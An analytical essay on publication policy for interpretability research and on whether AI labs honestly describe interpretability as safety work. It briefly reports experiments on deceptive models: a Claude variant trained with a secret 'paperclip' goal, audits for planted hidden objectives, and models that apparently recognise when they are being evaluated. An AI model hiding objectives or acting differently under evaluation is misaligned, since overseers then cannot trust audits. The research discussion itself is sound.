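A country or company can keep an interpretability finding from its rivals only until the researchers publish it. In a 2023 post on when researchers should publish, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no single rule would work for every case. They thought the usual case for publishing was strong. Alignment is probably hard, so many people need to build on one another's results, and newcomers need to read existing work to join the field. Researchers also check their work more carefully when they expect others to read it.

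They weighed this against the possible gain in capabilities, and recommended what they called differential publishing. A researcher first judges how much a result would help alignment compared with capabilities. Results with high capability potential go first to a few trusted people and organisations, while results with low potential go to everyone. Channels such as the forum LessWrong fall in between, because an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment, while most of the audience at a big machine-learning conference cares more about making models better.

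Hobbhahn and Chan were cautious about publishing because nobody can take back a published idea, and because a few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm. A team that publishes five minor results without trouble has learned little about what would happen if it published a major one.

| Form of release | Who can use it for safety | Who can use it for capabilities | Main cost to the research |
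|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy within one lab | That lab | That lab | Nobody outside can check it |
| Trusted circle | Members | Members who break their promise | Newcomers stay out, and security takes time |
| Delayed publication | The lab now, everyone later | The lab now, everyone later | Others repeat the work in the meantime |
| Open paper | Anyone who can rebuild the method | Anyone who can rebuild the method | Small |
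| Open tool | Anyone with a model to examine | Anyone with a model to improve | Somebody has to maintain the software |

### Secrecy inside a lab

In 2023, Nicholas Kross considered a hypothetical lab that studies only interpretability and can read everything outsiders publish but releases nothing. Because the lab keeps its work secret, no other developer's models become safer. Kross expected that if the lab shared its work with a few leading companies, they would use it to make their models stronger, even if they meant well. If it published, every other company could use the work this way too. Secrecy wouldn't prevent capability gains if the lab trained large models of its own.

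Kross granted that an organisation might avoid all these failures, but saw little evidence that the leading companies had policies for doing so. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a finding is more dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a way to change it. That rule now looks doubtful, because Goodfire's probe penalties changed how a model behaved and also made it solve more puzzles.

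Many new safety researchers take jobs at companies that build frontier models, so it matters whether an interpretability team can keep its findings from colleagues who build the models. Readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about this. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help with capabilities, mainly because people want to impress their colleagues. Another expected the team to choose its own research almost freely. Neither offered evidence from inside the company. A strict separation would also have prevented Anthropic from using its explanation of Claude's Russian answers to look for the faulty training data.

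Secrecy also removes outside checks. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. If the two papers had been internal reports at rival companies, nobody could have resolved the conflict. Such errors probably harm auditors more than engineers, because an engineer who acts on a false finding will usually notice that the model has not improved, while an auditor who wrongly concludes that a model is honest may see no sign of the mistake.

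### A trusted circle

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares wrote that he wanted researchers in different organisations to share their findings freely with one another but with nobody else. If he could coordinate everyone, these researchers would also promise not to use what they learned for capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use it wisely. He accepted that this would slow research down. He also thought it much more important for people doing open capabilities research to stop publishing.

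Lucius Bushnaq expected deep understanding to bring large capability gains. He suggested setting up confidentiality agreements with vetting early, or at least having researchers promise secrecy on their honour, because making these arrangements later would take time when it was scarcest. A commenter under Soares's post also suggested a central list of trusted people, standard security levels for messages, and perhaps a forum off the public internet.

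*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* compares sharing results only within a closed circle to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories after the disease was eradicated, in case scientists needed them. The analogy makes containment look too easy, because people who have learned how to make a network more efficient take the idea with them to their next job.

A circle also has to include people at the companies that train frontier models, or its findings will not make those models safer. These members would work beside engineers who could use the findings, and many would own shares in the company. Stephen Casper, who was wary of risky research in general, thought that if anyone did it, it should be people with no stake in the possible windfall, which would rule out most employees of a frontier lab.

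Another objection is that if cautious researchers withdraw from open work, people who worry less about safety will do more of it, and may promote it more recklessly. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that this change might be small because commercial researchers already vastly outnumber cautious ones.

Examples of sharing circles that span several organisations are hard to find. In the 2023 discussion, one reader asked for case studies of sharing within a "local cluster". The proposer replied that, for lack of better ideas, it mostly meant keeping work inside a single research group. Another commenter recalled that physicists had once withheld results on reactor materials, but thought that such secrecy made sense only when researchers had a specific reason to fear a bomb. A closed interpretability network may have formed since then without becoming publicly known,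 because its members would have promised to keep it secret.

### Delayed publication

Google DeepMind provides the best-documented case of delay. As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from them. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research world. The newspaper's account came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

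An embargo on one finding gives a lab only a small lead. If a finding made capability research 10% faster (an invented figure), a six-month embargo would put the lab about 0.6 months ahead of its rivals. The lab would keep that lead after publication, when everyone moves at the same pace. A two-year embargo would put it 2.4 months ahead. Withholding several findings could give a lab a more serious lead, and a lab that always has a finding under embargo stays ahead as long as it keeps making new ones.

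Computer security researchers also delay publication, but they first tell the maker of the faulty program so it has time to fix the fault. A lab could similarly give a finding to its rivals' safety teams before their engineers could read about it. It is not obvious how this would fit with DeepMind's embargo, which was reportedly meant to keep competitors from benefiting.

The review may also hold back work that matters for safety. The FT reported that papers which could expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products had become harder to publish. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work in which Google's own models did worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A safety audit that finds a serious fault would fall into one of these groups. DeepMind's interpretability team has nevertheless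 continued to publish. It released its negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, just before the FT's report, though the failure of a research method is less awkward for Google to publish than a fault in Gemini. Later that year, the team publicly explained its change of strategy.

Delaying publication may make it harder to keep researchers. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and its share had fallen to 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki's researchers say the publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's attractions. The figures can't show how much, because the earlier period ended long before the FT's report, and staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and Google's position in the race.

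Staff departures also weaken secrecy. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the latest twelve months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Even if they take no documents, they know which approaches worked and which failed, and an embargo on a paper does not remove that knowledge.

### Open papers

One of Hobbhahn and Chan's readers argued for openness on the grounds that a new paper should speed up interpretability more than capabilities, because interpretability has far fewer researchers. Suppose there are 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capability researchers. A team of ten that keeps its result to itself withholds it from 90% of the people who would use it for safety. But if one in 100 capability researchers would find a use for the paper, publishing it would also help 100 of them, as many people as work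 on interpretability. The argument therefore works best for narrow results. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise thought that a paper describing yet another circuit carried very little risk. A general insight into how transformers work could easily be useful to more people in capabilities than in interpretability.

Neel Nanda strongly opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of them excited about capabilities, and he thought "do no harm" was too high a standard for such a field. He recommended asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracing indirect effects beyond that was too hard and would paralyse people. He told newcomers to stop worrying, because an unsupervised first project was unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities.

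An academic at the University of Melbourne supported recruiting widely for a different reason. Researchers there would publish something anyway, the academic argued, so it was better to interest them in interpretability than to leave them writing capability papers. Someone else in the discussion, who preferred invitation-only workshops, pointed out that interpretability papers can also lead people to capabilities work, since Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits had inspired Hyena. Publishing those papers seems to have done little harm so far, because no current leading model clearly depends on Hyena or H3. But this is only one case, and publishing a stronger finding might do more harm.

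Casper thought publishing mattered most for methods that make a network easier to interpret but worse at its task. Such a method does little to improve a rival's capabilities, and rivals are unlikely to develop it themselves.

Leading labs still publish a good deal together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Nanda, Bushnaq and Casper all co-wrote it, though they had given quite different answers about publishing in 2023. A list of unsolved problems is easy to publish because competitors learn where to look but don't get a technique.

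Anthropic went further in 2026 with its natural language autoencoders. It described how to train them, how often their descriptions were wrong and the results on Google's Gemma. A rival could build its own version from that account. Outsiders can check whether the method works on other models, but they can't fully repeat the audits of Claude because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. They have to trust the company about its own model.

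### Open and rented tools

The commenter 1a3orn thought that Soares and others underestimated the downside of secrecy because they imagined interpretability as a search for one big insight. A small group might keep such an insight to itself without losing much. But much of interpretability is software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and change small parts of it. 1a3orn pictured an interpretability package readily available to everyone who uses PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks.

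1a3orn expected this to speed up capabilities and considered it worthwhile. In 1a3orn's view, capabilities might be six months further ahead in five years, but anyone could look inside their models fairly easily, and people would do so to improve them. By the earlier comparison, this would narrow the gap between capabilities and safety only if wide use of the tools saved more than six months of safety work. 1a3orn didn't estimate that saving, which would depend on how many users looked for dangerous behaviour as well as errors.

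Some of this software already exists. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing circuits in open models, and Barez and colleagues published code notebooks with their 2026 survey. The notebooks reproduce important findings in the field, and newcomers can run them without belonging to a trusted group.

Goodfire publishes open research and charges customers to use its tools. When it launched Ember, a hosted service for examining and steering models, in December 2024, it promised to release the underlying sparse autoencoders within weeks. In January 2025 it announced open autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. Its newer product, Silico, is an AI agent for machine-learning research that began as an internal tool. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month, and research projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers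 can easily cost more than $1 million. Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

A company that rents out a tool can refuse customers or cut them off, which it can't do once anybody can download the tool. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, lists preventing misuse among its responsibilities. But its tools can also advance capabilities when used as intended, as when a business rents Silico to build a better model. The price of $12,000 a year is trivial for a frontier lab but large for a student, so without the promised discounts, renting would mainly give the tools to companies that want better products. Anthropic, a frontier developer, is an investor in Goodfire, so it has a stake in tools that its rivals could also rent.

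### Why racing makes the choice harder

Both publishing and withholding a finding can make a race worse. If the finding mainly makes models stronger, publishing it speeds up every developer without making any of them more careful, as in the two-lab example. If a lab that also builds frontier models withholds it, that lab gains a private lead and puts pressure on its rivals to catch up. An embargo has some of both effects, since the lab has a private lead until publication speeds up everyone.

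Deciding whether to publish is easier when a finding mainly reduces the effort needed to work carefully, because publishing it immediately lets every lab take more care. A lab could therefore publish its auditing methods and withhold anything that suggests a better architecture, which is roughly what differential publishing recommends.

It is hard to tell in time which findings will mainly help capabilities. Bushnaq doubted that anyone could, and expected people to find out only years after publication. The lab making the decision also has money at stake, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding a result out of caution or for profit. A lab acting out of caution would also have to stop its own engineers from using the result, and outsiders would need some way to check that it had. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could perhaps do this if their job covered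 research as well as finished models.

Soares's closed community would avoid the problem if its members kept their promise, because they would share the safety gain and forgo the capability gain. Racing makes the promise harder to keep, since a lab gains most from breaking it when its rivals are close behind. Casper saw some good in helping more cautious developers compete, which is an argument for letting such a lab keep its advantage. That argument depends on knowing which lab is more cautious, and each lab is likely to claim that it is.

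Nanda and Casper preferred to consider the risks of publishing when choosing what to research, so that researchers would not later have to decide whether to withhold their results. Nanda thought that if publishing a piece of research would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. Casper similarly held that work too risky to publish is often work to avoid.

Switching to a less risky project seems right when it would help safety about as much, but this advice is less useful for the deepest questions. Nanda himself thought superposition was well worth studying even though it might improve capabilities. If Bushnaq is right that alignment requires very deep understanding, avoiding all risky research would mean giving up the most important research. Another lab in the race might also take up the abandoned project. When a finding could help both safety and capabilities,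 only an enforceable agreement not to exploit it would let labs share the safety gain without the capability gain, and no lab is publicly known to have signed one.

### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the labs knows how many interpretability findings the labs have withheld. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that AI companies now keep private some research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas between them. If they are most likely to withhold commercially valuable findings, published research will understate how much interpretability has contributed to capabilities. It could also overstate the field's success, because researchers have little reason to publish on tools that failed.

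What outsiders know about interpretability's effect on capabilities can depend heavily on what labs choose to release. They know that OpenAI built learned attention sinks into gpt-oss because the company released the weights and described the design. OpenAI has not published a comparable description of o4-mini, its commercial model of similar ability. If it had used learned sinks only in models like o4-mini, outsiders would not know about what is now the clearest known case of a leading lab using a finding about model internals in its architecture.

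Companies' statements about their research are hard to test. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company has no hidden research agendas. He may well be right, but an outsider could confirm it only by seeing everything Goodfire does. Employees are better placed to know, and the public learned of DeepMind's publication rules because current and former scientists talked to a newspaper. No comparable account has yet described what a frontier lab does with its unpublished interpretability results.

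## What labs say about interpretability and whether it is honest

A lab that calls interpretability a safety measure may be making any of four claims. The purpose claim is that the lab does the research to improve safety. The effect claim is that the research makes the lab's models safer. The sufficiency claim is that the results justify releasing a model. The net-effect claim is that the lab's work as a whole, including building powerful models and competing to sell them, lowers the risk to the world.

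A lab can be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. For example, sincere researchers can produce tools that fail, and a company with good tools can still make the race more dangerous.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The lab keeps paying for work that helps auditors but not products | The researchers say they care about safety |
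| Effect | Auditors find more faults with the tool than with the best other method, and the lab acts on them | The tool produces plausible explanations |
| Sufficiency | Auditors rarely miss faults that others have planted in models like the one awaiting release | An audit finds nothing |
| Net effect | The world faces less danger than it would have without the lab | The lab's models are safer than its rivals' |

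### Testing the four claims

Motives are hard to observe, so the best evidence of why a lab does interpretability research is what it does when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's explanation of why Claude answered English questions in Russian is poor evidence of a safety motive, because any company would have wanted to fix that fault. Its search for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests is better evidence, because customers gain less from it. The strongest evidence would be a lab continuing to pay for audits that would probably delay a release.

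The effect claim needs a comparison like the one Anthropic made when it ran audits with and without its natural language autoencoder. It also needs a record of what the lab did afterwards, because an audit makes a model safer only if someone acts on it.

The sufficiency claim is much harder to support. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one model in ten has a hidden objective. In Anthropic's test, AI agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the planted objective in at most 15% of attempts. If an auditor with that success rate examines a model and finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

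(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 0.086

The audit has lowered the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 8.6%, assuming the auditor never raises a false alarm. An auditor who found 95% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 0.6%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of finding a hidden objective, would lower it to about 2%, but attempts with the same tool often fail for the same reason, such as reading the wrong layer.

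In the earlier example, a lab's tools cut the lag between dangerous capability and the safety work it requires from 12 months to 7. If the lab's products, and the competition they provoke, bring dangerous capability another 8 months closer, the lag grows to 15 months. The lab could then truthfully say that its tools make models safer, but the net-effect claim, that its whole programme reduces the danger, would be false. Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether a real lab's net-effect claim is true, because it would require a world without the lab.

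### The argument that labs mislead people

The charge of dishonesty has four premises:

1. A lab tells an audience that its interpretability research is a safety measure.
2. The lab expects the research to make its models more capable, or has already gained in this way.
3. The lab leaves this out when it speaks to that audience.
4. The audience would judge the lab differently if it knew.

If all four hold, the lab has misled its audience, even if every sentence it uttered was true. The first two are not enough. A railway that fits stronger brakes can honestly call them a safety measure even if they also let it run faster trains. A train's stopping distance is

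*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed and *a* is how strongly it brakes. If new brakes increase *a* by 44%, a train at the old speed stops in 31% less distance. The railway could instead run the train 20% faster, and it would need exactly the old distance to stop. Passengers would arrive sooner but be no better protected from an obstacle on the line. The railway would mislead them if it advertised the brakes while quietly planning the faster timetable, because they would assume that it meant to use the brakes to make the journey safer.

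Similarly, if interpretability research also improves capabilities, a lab's claim that it helps safety can still be true, but it is incomplete. Whether that matters depends on how the lab uses the capability gain and what it lets people believe.

The second premise is also harder to establish than critics sometimes assume. The best-known architectures that drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads came from other researchers, so they are little evidence that Anthropic hid a gain of its own. What labs do with their unpublished findings is unknown. A lab that discovers an unexpected gain has not been dishonest up to that point, but it would be if it kept describing the research as though the gain did not exist.

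Whether the third premise holds depends on the setting. Researchers who write a technical paper about detecting deception have no duty to list every way an engineer might use their method. But a company that cites its interpretability research when asking a legislature to trust it with dangerous models has a greater duty to disclose such uses.

The fourth premise fails for some audiences. Investors would mostly welcome a capability gain. So would some officials, since the Federation of American Scientists recommended the research to the US government partly because it might lead to better designs. But a researcher who wants to reduce risk might turn down a job if they learned that engineers use the team's findings to build stronger models, and a charity might decide that the company should pay for such work itself.

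The accusation of safetywashing applies only if the work *mainly* advances capabilities or reputation, so a project that helps auditors and engineers equally would not count. But a lab could be guilty of it without gaining any capability, by publishing research that improves its image and does little for safety.

### What Anthropic told the public

In March 2023, Anthropic published its core views on AI safety. The company described mechanistic interpretability as alignment research and hoped it would eventually allow something like a code review, in which people inspect a model for unsafe parts. It put capabilities research in a separate category and said it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

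These categories are a reasonable way to sort research by its aim. But they don't show what Anthropic would do when a finding from one category proved useful in the other, which was what worried safety researchers that spring.

Anthropic also argued that safety research needed powerful models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes how, in July 2023, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to test whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Such an experiment requires a capable model, but the researcher's employer need not sell one. Outside researchers could do much of the same work if labs gave them access. Much of the recent research on neurons used open models, and Anthropic trained one of its natural language autoencoders on Google's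 Gemma. The argument for staying at the frontier is therefore strongest for faults that appear only in the newest models, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

Amodei was more open about commercial motives in his April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability. He presented the research chiefly as a way to find dangerous faults in time. But he also told competitors that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially and gain a unique advantage from it, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. He wrote that rivals who disliked this should invest more in interpretability.

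For readers of that essay, the third premise fails, since Amodei announced the advantage himself and used it to push other companies to do more safety research. But he was describing the advantage a seller has when it can explain what its product did. Readers who knew about that advantage would not necessarily expect a different one, which is that a lab could use findings about a model's internals to train a stronger model.

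*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026, wanted interpretability to catch up. His call was also a frank admission about the effect claim, since a company that thought its tools were already good enough would not need the extra time.

### What Anthropic told investors

Two months later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Companies doing this in the United States have to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. That makes the prospectus useful to compare with an essay or a speech, although it also encourages lawyers to list even remote risks.

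The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times' sceptical column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in 318 pages and quotes Anthropic's warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

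In a draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and did not disclose how much it spent on them (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that the draft describes safety research as competing with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. One of Anthropic's backers objected that people were "just reacting to a draft", and the final wording may differ.

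Anthropic described safety to investors largely as an expense with an uncertain return. This is some evidence against the charge of dishonesty, because if the company privately saw its safety research as a way to build stronger models, it would have had good reason to tell investors, who would then pay more for the shares. The evidence is limited, because the statement covered all safety research, not just interpretability, and a cautious lawyer might have written it whatever the managers believed.

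Anthropic did offer investors one general reason to expect a return. It wrote that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Such reliability is a capability as well as a safety property, as the repair to Qwen's endless answers illustrated. The page on which Anthropic (2026) announced the filing describes the company as working on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", which has the same double meaning. A regulator may read "interpretable" as a promise that people can audit the model, and a bank as a promise that the model can justify turning down a loan.

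The draft was more careful about whether interpretability tools are enough to show that models are safe. Anthropic told investors that its models may be aware when they are being evaluated, which places a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. It also warned that dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed until after release. Given these warnings, it would be unfair to say that Anthropic presented its tools as proof that its models are safe.

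### Two messages about speed

Anthropic's statements about the net effect are harder to reconcile. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also promised continued investment in interpretability and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

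In the draft, by contrast, Anthropic had told investors that new models drive customer usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. After reading the public filing closely, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it will do more than admit outside evaluators only if the whole industry does the same. He also found that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his view, the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

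The two messages do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can release models steadily and still hold one back when it finds a serious fault, and Amodei's September essay did ask for coordination. But someone who heard only the promise on listing day would expect Anthropic to be more willing to fall behind than someone who had read the prospectus would.

Amodei tried to combine the two in an interview with CNBC. He compared AI that helps build AI to something that lets a driver go 200 miles per hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic's idea is to drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest to build the model properly. This is an honest way to describe a dual-use gain. In the railway example, Anthropic's approach would mean using part of the improvement for speed and most of it for safety.

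It also implies a number that outsiders can compare with the facts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Doubling 60 gives 120, well above 90. Amodei's figures are a metaphor rather than a measurement, and METR's comparison may not start from the same point as his. Still, the finding does not suggest that Anthropic has so far used most of its extra speed for caution.

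Anthropic has published one set of figures on how it divides its resources. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI. That week may not have been typical, and the figures depend on how Anthropic classified work with two uses. For example, if an autoencoder helps explain a fault that matters to both auditors and customers, the company could count the computing power as safety research, product research or some of each. Computing power is also a crude measure of interpretability work, because a useful probe needs very little of it.

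Anthropic's structure gives some support to its claim about purpose. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its leaders might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests.

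Whoever controls the votes, Anthropic still has to pay its bills. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, the company does not have to rush out a model to survive the coming year, but it can meet the later payments only by selling a great deal of AI. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) summarizes critics who expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety first.

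### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also presented interpretability as safety research. In July 2023, when it announced a team to align superintelligent AI, it named automated interpretability as a way to search a model's internals for problems. In November 2025 its researchers described small language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which made the circuits easier to trace. Such models need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, so an engineer would have little reason to build a product this way. That makes the project better evidence of a safety purpose than a tool that improves the product would be.

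By contrast, OpenAI benefited from a finding about model internals when it used learned attention sinks, but it did not call them a safety measure, so the first premise of the dishonesty charge is false in this case.

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, it publicly cited benefits for both safety and its products. Gemma Scope is a large set of sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, and DeepMind offered it to safety researchers. It hoped the tools would help guard against hallucinations as well as deception by AI agents. Customers often complain about hallucinations, so reducing them would also make the models better products.

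DeepMind's negative results from March 2025 are some evidence that it is honest about the effect claim. A company that wanted interpretability mainly for its image would have had good reason not to announce that simple probes beat its sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's reported embargo on sensitive papers weakens this evidence somewhat, since outsiders see only the results it lets its researchers publish.

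### A company that sells both benefits

Goodfire's business depends on both uses of interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025 and more than $100 million in 2026. It calls its aim "intentional design", which means using knowledge of a model's internals to decide what the model learns. Developers now mostly choose data and rewards, then see what the model has learned.

Goodfire is probably not hiding the capability gain, because many of its customers pay for it. It is easier to question whether its tools have the effect it claims, because training a model on a probe's score can make the probe less reliable. Whether customers who train this way get safer models depends on whether they fit new probes and check them, which Goodfire does not control once it has rented out the tool.

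Goodfire now openly sells help in improving models with interpretability methods, so a frontier lab that describes interpretability only as a safety measure can no longer plausibly say that it had not thought of the commercial use.

### Critics inside and outside the labs

In May 2024, Stephen Casper wrote that he was beginning to worry that safetywashing explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and a version of Claude with that feature turned up kept talking about the bridge. Casper had recorded beforehand what he expected the research to achieve, and the results fell short. He wanted to see sparse autoencoders beat other methods at a practical task, but he saw attractive examples instead.

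His complaint was about the claimed effect of interpretability, and from it he drew a tentative conclusion about purpose. DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes later supported him on their effect. Anthropic's audits are partly evidence against him, because the company later tested a tool against other methods on a planted objective and published an unflattering success rate. Disappointing results are weak evidence about motives anyway, since most ambitious research disappoints.

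Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warns of a false sense of control. People who see a vivid picture of a model's features may conclude that somebody understands the model. A lab could encourage this belief by showing such pictures whenever anyone asks about danger, without claiming that interpretability is enough to ensure safety. To avoid this, a lab that wants to be honest should publish how often its tools miss faults wherever it publishes their successes.

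Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has warned about pressure on safety researchers within labs. If wanting to impress colleagues draws these researchers towards questions that help build the next model, the claim that interpretability is done for safety could remain true of each researcher while becoming less true of the team. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the team would keep its name and continue publishing.

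The strongest criticism of the net effect came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He was criticising what the companies build, so his objection would stand even if interpretability worked well. Anthropic has not hidden that some of its staff are alarmed. Hubinger, for example, has publicly estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

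Amodei's reply to this criticism is that he hopes Anthropic's commercial success will start a "race to the top", according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. For interpretability, this would mean that rivals copy the audits, but they might copy only the parts that improve products. Outsiders could not tell which a rival had done from its announcement of a new interpretability team.

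### Whether incentives matter more than motives

In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Because companies keep some research private, they also considered what incentives a company would have to pursue each approach, such as a better reputation, lighter regulation or a more useful product.

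"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" found three approaches on which companies had published few or no papers and which they were unlikely to gain stronger incentives to pursue: building deliberately misaligned models to study, making systems of many AI agents safe, and designing AI that is safe from the start. Mechanistic interpretability was not among them.

The commercial benefit of interpretability is a partial defence of the labs. If interpretability also helps sell models, companies will probably keep funding it when money is short or a safety-minded executive leaves. A researcher who cares only about results might prefer that to a purer motive that might not survive the next budget cut, and so would not think the commercial benefit discredits the work.

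But a company with a commercial incentive will favour the parts of interpretability that make money. It has good reason to trace errors that customers notice and less reason to look for a hidden objective in its models that would embarrass it. The incentive also matters to others who fund safety research, such as charities and governments. If they knew a lab would pay for a project anyway, they could fund a neglected approach instead, so the lab would mislead them by saying the project had no commercial benefit.

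### Disclosures that outsiders could check

In his 2025 essay, Amodei suggested that governments could at least require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. That would help people judge the effect claim, but it would not reveal how the same companies use interpretability to improve models, and the second and third premises depend on that.

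A fuller disclosure would therefore include the ways a lab uses interpretability to improve capabilities. The lab could log each time an interpretability finding led it to change a model's architecture, training data, rewards or weights, and record whether the change was meant to help safety, performance or both. The entry for Claude's Russian answers would mention the faulty translations and what Anthropic did about them. Rivals would like to read the log, so the lab could show it in full to outside evaluators and publish only the number of entries of each kind, or release the details after a year.

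In the second disclosure, the lab would report, for every major release, what its interpretability team examined, what the team found and what the company did as a result, even if the answer was nothing. Failures and uneventful audits matter as much as successes, because three changed decisions out of four audits would be far more impressive than three out of 400. The lab could also write down before an audit which findings would delay the release, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing the results.

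Outside access would let evaluators check the other two disclosures. They would need to run their own tools on the model's activations, choose which layers to read, and see the proposals in which teams justified their funding requests. They could also test the lab's auditors by planting faults in copies of its models. If the auditors found all 30 planted faults, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the auditors miss fewer than about 10% of faults of that kind. This would not justify a release by itself, because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, but it would provide a measurement in place of a general assurance.

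The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of this work. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace suggests that an outside group can publish findings a company may dislike. How freely evaluators can report would depend on the terms of access. An evaluator who needs the lab's permission to publish, or depends on the lab for next year's contract, may leave out the capability uses too.
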